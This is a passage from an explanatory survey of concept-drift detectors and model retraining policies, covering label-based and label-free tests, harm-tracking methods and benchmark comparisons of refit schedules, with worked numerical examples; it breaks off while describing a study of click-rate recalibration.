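Drift detectors are meant to show when something has probably changed, so that a rule can update the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) divides them into those that need labels (the true outcomes) and those that use only the model's inputs. Labels let an analyst measure directly whether predictions have got worse, but they may come late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. An analyst who uses only the inputs can test for changes at once, but can't be sure that they matter.

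### Detectors that use ground truth

The simplest check is the ratio of expected to observed outcomes. If a click model predicts 22,000 clicks on a million ads and users make 20,000, the ratio is 1.1. Chance would typically move the count by about 150, so the model is clearly predicting too many clicks.

A weekly flu model has far fewer labels, so analysts have to combine its errors over time. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small errors in the same direction:

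S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k).

Here e_t is the week's error (the estimate minus the official figure) divided by the standard deviation of these errors in normal times. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up, and the test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of low estimates doesn't delay the detection of later high ones.

In this example k is 0.5 and h is 4, and the estimates start to run too high in week 5:

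| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes in week 9, although no single error reached 2. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect estimates that are too low.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about every 340 weeks and take about eight weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Raising h to 5 increases the time between false alarms to about 940 weeks and the detection delay to about ten weeks. Every detector has this trade-off between false alarms and delay in some form.

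DDM, short for drift detection method, is for models whose predictions are either right or wrong. It tracks the error rate p over all t cases so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It also stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm when

p + s > p_min + 3 s_min.

Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its first 1,000 cases wrong and 20 percent after that. DDM raises an alarm after about 240 more cases. If the error rate had stayed at 10 percent for the first 10,000 cases, DDM would need about 640, because the earlier correct predictions hold down the average error rate.

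ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, avoids this problem by dropping old results. It keeps a window of recent errors, splits it into an older and a newer part at many points, and compares the average error of the two parts at each split. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows in stable periods and shrinks after a break, much as in Mazzetto and Upfal's method.

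All these tests can also react when the cases simply become harder, as tweets did in 2018. A newly trained model might then do no better than the old one.

### How the error-based detectors compare

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets with known drift. ADWIN caught the most drifts and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM and the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, raised fewer false alarms but were slower. Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift, and no detector was best on every measure.

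They also showed how much a detector's record depends on the model it monitors. These are some of their results for one artificial dataset with gradual drift and three standard types of model:

| Model | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Delay in cases | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
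| | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with the Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes. Its shortest average delay, 358 cases, is misleading because the average includes only the drifts that DDM detected, and with that model it missed four out of five.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, inserting artificial drift at random points, for example by swapping two labels. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best. However, SEED, which compares short-term with long-term statistics, was among the detectors most prone to false alarms in Iovine and colleagues' test. Different detector settings may partly explain this, since Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each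 detector on six datasets before testing it on the seventh, which clearly improved on the default settings.

An oversensitive detector will always look fast, so detection delays are hard to compare unless the detectors have equally low false alarm rates. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore first adjusts each detector until it raises no false alarms on data without drift, then tests it on new data.

### Detectors that need no labels

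The population stability index (PSI) compares how cases are spread over a set of groups. If p_i is the old share of group i and q_i is the new share, then

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i).

Suppose the share of a platform's users who are under 30 rises from 50 to 70 percent. The younger group contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067 and the older group −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102, so the index is about 0.17.

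By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as drift, so this change would not raise an alarm. Solozobov uses 0.25 for loans and describes both cut-offs as industry heuristics. Neither depends on sample size. With ten groups and a large reference sample, random variation alone gives an average index of about 9/n for n new cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.009 for 1,000, so a cut-off that is far too low for 50 cases may be too high for 1,000.

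In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift, using a cut-off of 0.2 for the index. The index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test has the opposite problem, because in large samples it flags changes too small to matter. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, 50 percent of the old users and 70 percent of the new ones are under 30, so the gap at that age is 0.2. For two samples of n cases each, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 cases and 0.002 for a million. With a million users in each sample, a change from 50 to 50.2 percent under 30 would therefore count as drift. Solozobov cites a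 study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

PSI and the KS test normally examine one input at a time. They would miss a change in which searches for "fever" and "cough" stopped rising together but each remained as common as before. A kernel distance, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole cases using a function k that is close to 1 for similar cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

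MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If old and new cases come from the same distribution, the distance between them is zero apart from noise. To estimate this noise, analysts shuffle the old and new cases together many times and recalculate the distance. The method can in principle detect any change in the inputs, but how well it works depends on the choice of k. With default settings, it missed nearly all of Singh's artificial shifts in age, even one of 20 years, while the KS test detected drift on up to 90 percent of the days when it was present.

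Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If its AUC on held-out cases is near 0.5, it can't distinguish them. Singh set the alarm at 0.6, which is exactly the AUC a classifier would achieve from the change in age groups from 50/50 to 70/30. That change is too small to reach the customary PSI cut-off, just large enough to set off Singh's alarm, and significant in a KS test with 100 cases in each sample. Analysts can also inspect the classifier to find out which inputs changed.

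Analysts can apply any of these tests to a model's predictions as well as its inputs. A sudden rise in the share of posts that a model labels as anti-vaccine is worth investigating, even before anyone has read the posts.

### What unlabelled tests cannot detect

In the city where one ill person in ten searches for a symptom, 2,000 ill people produce 200 searches. Suppose illness falls by half just as a new search suggestion doubles the share of ill people who search. There are still 200 searches, so the model still estimates 2,000 ill people, but the true number is 1,000. No test based only on searches or estimates can detect the error, because neither has changed.

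If P(x) stays the same, no unlabelled test can detect a change in P(y | x), however large, because the distribution of anything calculated from x, including the model's predictions, also stays the same.

Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans issued between 2008 and 2018. Reversing the recorded outcome of up to a quarter of the loans did not change the readings of the four unlabelled monitors in any year. Because the monitors don't use outcomes, this result was inevitable and only confirms that the test was set up correctly. In a second comparison, adding noise to some inputs gave the same readings whether or not Solozobov also reversed outcomes, so the monitors could not distinguish a change in inputs alone from the same change combined with concept drift. Similarly, *What Changed?* reports that the detector D3, which uses only inputs, missed every case of concept drift.

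Concept drift often changes the inputs, as in the original example, where searches doubled. A test without labels would detect that change but could not show whether concept drift or an epidemic caused it.

### When the inputs change and accuracy does not

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, not on whether it is covariate shift or label shift. They illustrate this with artificial examples of label shift between two classes. The error rates below follow from their set-up, with the best possible model for the old mix:

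| Classes | Share in class 1 | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | 70% → 30% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Overlapping | 25% → 75% | 12.7% | 26.0% |
| Overlapping | 25% → 10% | 12.7% | 8.7% |

The shift in the first row is large but lowers accuracy only slightly, because the model rarely confuses the classes. The shift in the third row improves accuracy because it makes the harder class rarer. A test for any change in the inputs would raise an alarm in all three cases if the samples were large enough.

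Whether a change is harmful also depends on how an operator uses the predictions. The doubled search volume ruined the flu model's calibration but not its ranking of the new weeks, so a monitor that tracked only ranking would have classified the change as harmless.

Long-running monitors can also stop helping operators decide when to update a model if new data differ so much from old data that the alarm is always on. In Solozobov's loan data, before any artificial changes, the PSI for the inputs was above 0.5 in every year after 2008. From 2012 on, all four monitors were above their thresholds every year.

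### Tracking harm directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm only when a model's error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. It works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases from before deployment and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper bound, U.
2. After deployment, update the average error each time labels arrive and subtract another margin. This gives a lower bound, L_t.
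3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + tolerance.

The margin in step 2 is wide enough to stay valid however often the error is checked. If the average error since deployment never exceeds the old error by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ. This guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but it doesn't assume any particular type of drift. Labels can arrive late or cover only some cases.

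This protection makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a model was wrong on 10 percent of 1,000 old cases, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and δ is 5 percent, split equally between the two bounds. With the simplest margins in the paper, U is about 14.3 percent, so L_t must exceed 19.3 percent to raise an alarm. The margin for new cases is about 15 points after 100 cases and 6 points after 1,000. After 1,000 new cases, the test would raise an alarm only if the model had got about a quarter of them wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend more complicated margins that also use the variance of the errors and are often much narrower.

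Even a perfect estimate of the average error rate would be slow to reflect a late change. If the error rate jumps from 10 to 20 percent after 10,000 cases, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 15 percent. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. This gives a weaker guarantee, only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

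In tests on images, the method distinguished harmful changes from changes that only looked dramatic. Of the alterations to handwritten digits, only slightly moving or distorting them consistently harmed a classifier, although people would probably find this the mildest change. Among three levels of artificial fog on photographs, only the densest was consistently harmful. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected detection delay when the increase in loss is larger.

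### Betting against "nothing has changed"

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses labels, but for each new case it calculates the share p of reference cases with a larger error, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but small values become more common if the model has got worse.

A conformal test martingale tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on small p-values. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a case with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and fourteen such cases in a row would turn 1 unit into 111. In practice, the method spreads the money over several bets. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1 and the probability that the money ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely.

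In the ordinary version, a harmless change in users can also cause an alarm. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. If users become younger, the method compares the model's errors on them mainly with its earlier errors on young users. A second martingale uses only the inputs. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, concept drift is the likely cause. If both raise alarms, the inputs may have changed too much for the weighting to correct.

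The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are right and that any dependence on past cases does not involve their order. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition after finding that their theorem was wrong without it. They say the correction does not affect the experiments.

In earlier simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the ordinary version consistently detected only sharp changes, and it behaved similarly under slow drift whether the drift was harmful or benign. The evidence of a change can also fade as the changed data become the norm. Prinster and colleagues' weights address changes in the mix of inputs, but the martingale still doesn't measure how much accuracy has fallen.

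### Using a few labels, or none

Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few real labels with many supplied by a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error = (error on unlabelled cases, by the model's labels) + (true error on labelled cases − error on the same cases, by the model's labels).

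Suppose the error rate on 1,500 unlabelled posts is 12 percent when measured against the second model's labels. On 100 posts that people have labelled, the true error rate is 18 percent, but measured against the second model's labels it is 14 percent. The second model's labels understate the error rate there by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the stream is 12 + 4 = 16 percent. This correction removes the second model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the second model is, though a more accurate one makes the estimate more precise. The labelled posts must be a random sample of the same stream, which they wouldn't be if only the most active users supplied labels.

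The table compares these methods with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Prinster and colleagues counted cases after an abrupt change. Zhang and colleagues counted steps, each with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, after the true average error had passed the tolerance.

| Test data | Alternative method | Its delay | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | Weighted martingale | 116 | 537 |
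| Bike rentals | Weighted martingale | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | Weighted martingale | 173 | 803 |
| Photographs with growing noise | Few labels plus a model | about 160 | about 200 |
| Questions to a language model | Few labels plus a model | about 220 | about 250 |

The martingales were more than three times as fast, with the same 1 percent limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But they respond to any unexplained change in the errors, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has to establish that average error has risen. In versions that instead limit how often false alarms occur, the advantage was much smaller, with delays of 102 against 111 cases for medical spending and 156 against 154 for bike rentals.

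Adding a second model's labels brought only a modest gain, even though the method used 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one. Zhang and colleagues also generally allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that might trigger an expensive refit. The alarm on the language-model task came at step 450 instead of about 500 when they used a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, and a method that adjusted how much to rely on it.

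If there are no new labels, the analyst has to estimate the errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model on old labelled data to predict where the main model makes large errors. The second model's exact predictions are often poor, so they use it only to flag cases likely to have a large error, and monitor the share flagged.

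Suppose it correctly flagged 16 percent of the old cases and falsely flagged another 4 percent. If it now flags 30 percent of the new cases, and still falsely flags no more than 4 percent, then at least 26 percent of the new cases have large errors, compared with the 16 percent correctly flagged before. The method adds margins for sampling error and then limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test does.

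The guarantee depends on false flags not becoming more common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in their experiments, but once the model is in use, nobody can check whether the condition holds without labels. New slang, for instance, might lead the second model to flag posts that the main model classifies correctly. The method also can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

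They tested the flagging method on US census data by training income models on each state's 2014 data and applying them to other states and years. The method detected 48 percent of harmful shifts, and 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with estimated errors simply substituted for true ones, detected 1 percent of the shifts, and 19 percent of its alarms were false.

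### Repeated tests and seasonal patterns

A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if used once. If analysts run it on independent data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 percent. If they test each of 14 inputs every day, they run 420 tests and should expect 21 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of the 420 tests would need a significance level of about 0.01 percent. This limits false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect. The correction is also stricter than necessary when successive tests reuse most of the same data, because their results are closely related. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that a standard bound exceeded its 10 percent limit on false alarms when they recalculated it continuously, while a betting-based bound stayed within the limit. Correcting the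 standard bound for repeated use made it less sensitive than the betting-based one.

Singh's study offers little evidence on whether the correction reduces false alarms. Singh writes that it greatly reduced them, but the study's tables list the same number with and without it.

Seasonal patterns cause false alarms even when each test is valid. A monitor that compares December with October would flag the usual winter rise in flu searches every year, and one that compares Sunday with Friday would flag ordinary weekend changes in behaviour. Comparing each period with the same season or weekday in the past helps, but a weekly flu model has only one earlier December to compare with for each year of past data.

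Forecast errors can follow patterns too, as those of Google Flu Trends did. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades over the following weeks, their long-run average varies about 1.7 times as much as it would if the errors were independent. A CUSUM threshold that assumes independence would produce far more false alarms than planned. An analyst can reduce the problem by modelling the usual pattern, then monitoring the remaining errors.

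The benchmarks provide little guidance on whether detectors mistake seasonal changes for drift. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled their datasets before inserting artificial drift, which removed any seasonal patterns along with any drift already in the data. This makes it clear when the artificial drift begins, but a detector that did well on these datasets might still raise an alarm every winter.

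### Rare outcomes and small groups

When an outcome is rare, detecting drift depends more on the number of events than on the number of cases. If a model predicts that one user in 1,000 will make a purchase, the expected number from 10,000 users is 10. Even if the model is right, about one such sample in 15 will have five or fewer purchases. With 100,000 users, 50 purchases instead of the expected 100 would be clear evidence of a problem.

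A serious failure can also barely change the overall error rate. Suppose one post in 1,000 mentions a lost job, and a classifier that used to find 80 percent of these posts now finds only 40 percent. Its error rate rises by just 0.04 percentage points. Monitoring recall on job-loss posts would reveal the problem, but someone has to find and label enough of those posts. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also allows different weights for different mistakes, so a missed job loss could count as much as 100 false alarms from the classifier. But the larger maximum loss widens the margins, so the test may still need many labels.

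Errors in different groups can cancel out in an overall measure. If a click model expects 1,500 clicks from younger users and 500 from older ones, and each group makes 1,000, the overall ratio of expected to observed clicks is 1. An average can also hide a large error in a small group. If the error rate for 5 percent of users rises from 10 to 30 percent, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 percent, which is within a tolerance of 5 points.

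In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) built 2,760 test problems to study drift that affects all or only part of the data. They note that detectors have difficulty identifying partial drift accurately. Monitoring each group separately helps if the analyst knows which groups to check. But a group with 5 percent of the users takes 20 times as long to supply the same number of labels as the full user base, and each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

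An error estimator can sometimes find the groups a model handles badly without being given a list of them. Amoukou and colleagues took a type of photo classifier known to do badly on blond men and gradually increased the share of blond men in the photos. Their flagging method, using estimated errors, tracked the change almost as well as a version that used the true errors. But the estimator had learned from labelled photos in which the weakness was already present. If a model starts to fail for a group it used to handle well, and that group's inputs look the same as before, only new labels from that group can reveal the failure.

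## Controlled comparisons of update schedules

An operator who refits a model every week can't see how monthly refits would have done over the same period. Researchers can find out by replaying archived data several times, with a different update policy each time. Most of their comparisons involve some of these policies:

- Never update: the first model stays in use throughout.
- Scheduled: refit at fixed intervals.
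- Error-triggered: refit when the recent error rate passes a threshold.
- Detector-triggered: refit when a drift detector such as ADWIN, which compares older and newer errors, raises an alarm.
- Incremental: adjust the model a little after each labelled case. This can run alongside any of the others.

### Three kinds of drift, a budget and a delay

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared all five schedules in 3,933 runs. The main test used a simple linear classifier on artificial streams of 10,000 cases, each with ten inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. Halfway through, the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed at once (abrupt drift), over 1,000 cases (gradual drift), or back and forth every 1,000 cases (recurring drift).

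Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 refits, which the scheduled policy spread evenly over the stream. A refitted model went into use after a delay of 11 to 520 cases in the main runs, and the next refit couldn't start until then. Labels arrived immediately after each prediction.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the drift began. The last column averages over the three kinds of drift.

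| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring | With incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 77.1 |
| Error-triggered | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 77.2 |
| Detector-triggered (ADWIN) | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 77.2 |
| Never refit | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 77.4 |

Without incremental updating, the schedule beat both triggered policies by 9 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. The triggered policies did better than the schedule only under recurring drift, where they could refit soon after each switch, but the error-triggered policy's lead of about 4 points could have been due to chance.

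With incremental updating, the choice of policy hardly mattered. Dasari made 54 paired comparisons across this stream and two real datasets, and counted a difference as practically important if it exceeded 2 percentage points and was large relative to its variation between runs. None met this standard, whereas 44 of 54 did without incremental updating. Delays of 2,050 cases made no difference either, because the model in use had already adapted by the time a refit arrived.

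The real datasets were records of network traffic, labelled harmless or malicious, and loans from the lending platform LendingClub. Dasari added artificial drift to both. When the model stayed fixed between refits, the schedule had the highest average accuracy on both datasets. Incremental updating helped much more on network traffic than on loans. On network traffic, a model that never refitted but learned from every case was 96.0 percent accurate, against 84.4 percent for scheduled refits alone. On loans the figures were 71.5 and 70.4 percent. Each real dataset supplied only three streams, so these results are less certain than those from the artificial data, which came in ten random versions.

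### Why the triggered policies lost

The error-triggered policy wasted most of its refits before the drift. It refitted the model when more than 27 percent of the last 200 predictions were wrong, and the normal error rate was 23.8 percent. Chance typically moves the error rate over 200 predictions by about 3 points, so the rate would exceed the threshold about one time in seven without any drift.

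With the shortest delay, the policy used its whole budget, an average of 11.7 refits, before the drift and so made none after it. Under abrupt drift, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, about the same as never refitting. With the longest delay, accuracy rose to 71.7 percent, because a refit in progress blocked further false alarms and left some of the budget for later.

That is slightly better than the schedule, which averaged 70.3 percent and fell by less than a percentage point between the shortest and longest delays. The schedule's advantage under abrupt drift therefore came largely from a badly set threshold. The error rate roughly doubled after the break, so a threshold of 35 percent would probably have avoided most false alarms and still detected the change quickly. Dasari tried 35 percent during calibration but chose 27 percent, partly because the selection rule favoured fast detection.

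ADWIN, by contrast, used too little of its budget. Under gradual drift it used only 30 percent, because errors rose too slowly to create a sharp difference between older and newer cases. Long delays also blocked many of the few alarms it raised, and its budget use fell to 23 percent across the three kinds of drift.

Delays can also disrupt a schedule. The plan for 20 refits called for one every 500 cases, but the longest delay was 520 cases. At that delay, each refit that ran blocked the next one, so only about 10 of the 20 ran. Operators can avoid this by keeping the interval between refits longer than the delay.

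Dasari considered five real datasets and kept only those in which drift clearly lowered accuracy. One of the three rejected datasets contains 590,000 payment transactions, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. Between its first and second halves, 190 of the 428 inputs showed statistically significant shifts, but the model did not consistently lose accuracy. In samples of that size, even tiny shifts are statistically significant. The drift detector ADWIN, which monitored the model's errors rather than its inputs, used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

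Because some datasets were rejected, the main results show only which policy works best when harmful drift is certain to come. An operator who doesn't know whether it will come may find that most updates achieve nothing.

### Incremental updating with neural networks

A linear classifier is easy to update one case at a time, but neural networks may be harder. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) found this in *When to Retrain after Drift*, where they compared incremental updating with a full refit on data collected after each alarm. They tested both on forecasts of body movements, car sensor readings, a simulated chemical plant and artificial chaotic systems.

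For a simple neural network, the mean squared error on body movements was 7.1 with refits and 412.6 with incremental updates. For a transformer, a more complex network, it was 11.0 with refits and 22.1 with incremental updates. The large error of 412.6 suggests that the incremental updates had become unstable, which smaller adjustments might have prevented. Incremental updating had the lower error in one comparison, the transformer on car sensor data.

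The amount of new data used in a refit also mattered. The simple network did better on the chemical plant data with 512 observations than with 128 or 2,048, but 512 gave its worst results on the body movement data. Refitting soon after an alarm leaves little new data to train on, but waiting for more keeps the outdated model in use longer.

Fujiwara and colleagues therefore designed a test of whether enough data have arrived. It predicts each new observation from those collected since the alarm, then repeats the prediction with increasing weight on the most similar earlier observations. If the extra weight never makes the predictions worse, and there are enough similar observations, the system refits the model. This method did about as well as waiting for the best fixed amount of data, which an operator couldn't know in advance.

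### Counting the cost of each refit

Dasari's comparison capped the number of refits but did not reward methods for using fewer. ADWIN used fewer than the cap allowed, which lowered its accuracy with no offsetting benefit to its score. Other studies penalise refits as well as errors, which can change the ranking.

An early example is *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis. Their method estimates the harm of keeping an old model, mainly using its recent errors on cases similar to those it now has to predict. For example, if the prices of studio flats change but customers ask only about mansions, refitting the model may not be worthwhile.

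One study measured how far each policy's total cost exceeded that of the best schedule chosen in hindsight, averaged over a range of refit costs. On electricity market data, the excess was 8 percent for the version of its cost-aware method that refits above a threshold, 17 percent for never refitting, 157 percent for the detector DDM and 286 percent for ADWIN. The detectors were slightly more accurate than the cost-aware method, at 72 to 73 percent against 68, but they refitted 12 to 20 times, compared with about 2. At most of the refit costs tested, the extra accuracy did not justify that many refits.

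Regol and colleagues objected that this method assumes fairly stable data and a prediction task that stays equally difficult. Their own method refits the model when a cautious forecast indicates that refitting would lower the total cost. It forecasts accuracy with a small regression fitted to the results of earlier models. The regression's inputs are the dates of the training and test data, the gap between them, and measures of how far the data have shifted.

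The table shows their results on electricity prices. A cost of 1 is the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

| Policy | Refits at a price of 0.9 | Total cost | Refits at a price of 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Cost-aware threshold | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Cost-aware schedule | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Performance forecast | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
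| Best in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

When the penalty for refitting was high, perfect foresight would have led to no refits. ADWIN still made one because its alarms don't depend on that penalty. When the penalty was low, the forecasting method made 2.5 refits and came closest to the lowest possible overall penalty, though perfect foresight would have led to more than twice as many refits.

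These findings are compatible with Dasari's. A detector can refit a model too rarely for it to recover from a major break when refits carry no penalty up to a limit, and too often when each refit carries a high penalty. The best schedule also depends on the size of the penalty. About half the scheduled refits in Dasari's test came before the drift, when they could do little good, so the schedule would have looked worse in a study that penalised each refit.

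Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, also counted costs. A trigger that combined several measures of drift matched the 75 percent average accuracy of scheduled refitting, with 1.4 refits instead of 3 and a cost of 108 instead of 161. Never refitting gave 69 percent accuracy at a cost of 55. They simulated the shifts and gave few details of how, so it is hard to know when the savings would recur.

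### A policy that learns when to update

V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, used the LinUCB algorithm to learn from experience when to update a model that predicts flight delays. For each batch of 200 flights, whose labels arrived late, the algorithm chose whether to update the model or wait. LinUCB estimates the reward of each option from the current state and adds a bonus for options it has less data on. The reward was the change in the model's F1, which combines precision and recall, minus penalties for computing time and frequent updates.

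The learned policy made about 9 updates, compared with roughly 58 for a schedule that updated every ten batches. The learned policy's F1 was 0.207, compared with 0.172 for that schedule, and its updates took 88 percent less computing time. It also beat a schedule with about the same number of updates, so updating less often doesn't explain the whole advantage.

However, the underlying model was barely better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on delayed and punctual flights, was 50.6 percent with the learned policy and 50.9 percent with the schedule. About 17.5 percent of the flights were delayed, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 of about 0.30, higher than any policy achieved. A policy could raise F1 just by making the model predict more delays. F1 even rose slightly when labels arrived ten batches late. The study shows that an algorithm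 can learn to update sparingly, but it's weak evidence that the timing of its updates improved the predictions.

The choice of reward also had a large effect, so the operator of a learned policy still has to decide which errors matter. When V and Ji rewarded changes in accuracy instead of F1, the algorithm made about 169 updates, and F1 was lower.

### When refitting less often does little harm

The best evidence for infrequent refitting comes from retail sales. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten types of model, each fitted to thousands of products at once. The tests used daily sales of 28,298 Walmart items (counting each product in each shop separately) and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. The schedules ranged from refitting every week to not refitting for a year.

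For most of the models, accuracy hardly changed. Even after a year without refitting, the error of the sales forecasts rose by less than 5 percent. On the weekly data, refitting less often improved the forecasts. Estimates of the range within which sales would fall were more sensitive, but worsened by no more than about 5 to 6 percent on the daily data. Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75 percent.

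Zanotti attributes this to stable demand without notable concept drift, and warns that the result may not hold elsewhere. Two features of the test also made refitting less important. The models used recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts could follow a change in demand without new parameters. Flu models that use recent CDC figures have the same advantage. Each refit also used all past data, which covered at least two years of daily sales, so another week added less than 1 percent and could hardly change the model. A short moving window might have shown a larger effect, but it could have been harmful if the shorter history made the estimates noisier.

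### Rescaling against refitting

The studies so far mostly concern when to refit. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) also tested whether rescaling the output would be enough. They fitted a model of loan defaults to loans issued before 2010 and followed four policies through 2018, using 1.35 million loans in total.

The rescaling used isotonic regression, which corrects each predicted probability without reversing the order of any two predictions. Each year, the researchers fitted this correction to the previous year's loans. Under the refitting policy, they instead re-estimated the whole model each year using data from the last three years. Under a selective policy, the choice between these repairs depended on measures of drift, ranking and calibration.

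They measured calibration by sorting the predictions into bins:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average prediction in bin b − observed rate in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average change in calibration error.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
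| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Rescale yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Refit yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rescaling improved calibration almost as much as refitting did, at a fifth of the assumed cost. It didn't improve the ranking, and it made performance less steady from year to year, probably because each correction was fitted to one year's conditions and applied the next.

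The selective policy refitted once and rescaled twice in nine years, and achieved about 60 percent of the gain in AUC from yearly refits. Some of this gain may have come from a larger training set, since the first model had seen only loans from mid-2007 to 2009. The cost estimate is also rough, because Rahman and Tabassum assumed that a refit costs five times as much as a rescaling. On that assumption, one refit and two rescalings cost 7 units rather than the reported 12, unless the total includes the initial training. They also chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on, and the uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap.

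In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) tested rescaling on real click data from 40.4 million ad showings recorded over ten days in 2014. Liu trained three models on five days of data and used them to predict clicks over the next four. Before each test period, Liu fitted a correction to data from the preceding hours, using either isotonic regression or Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters. A second round began one day later in the data.

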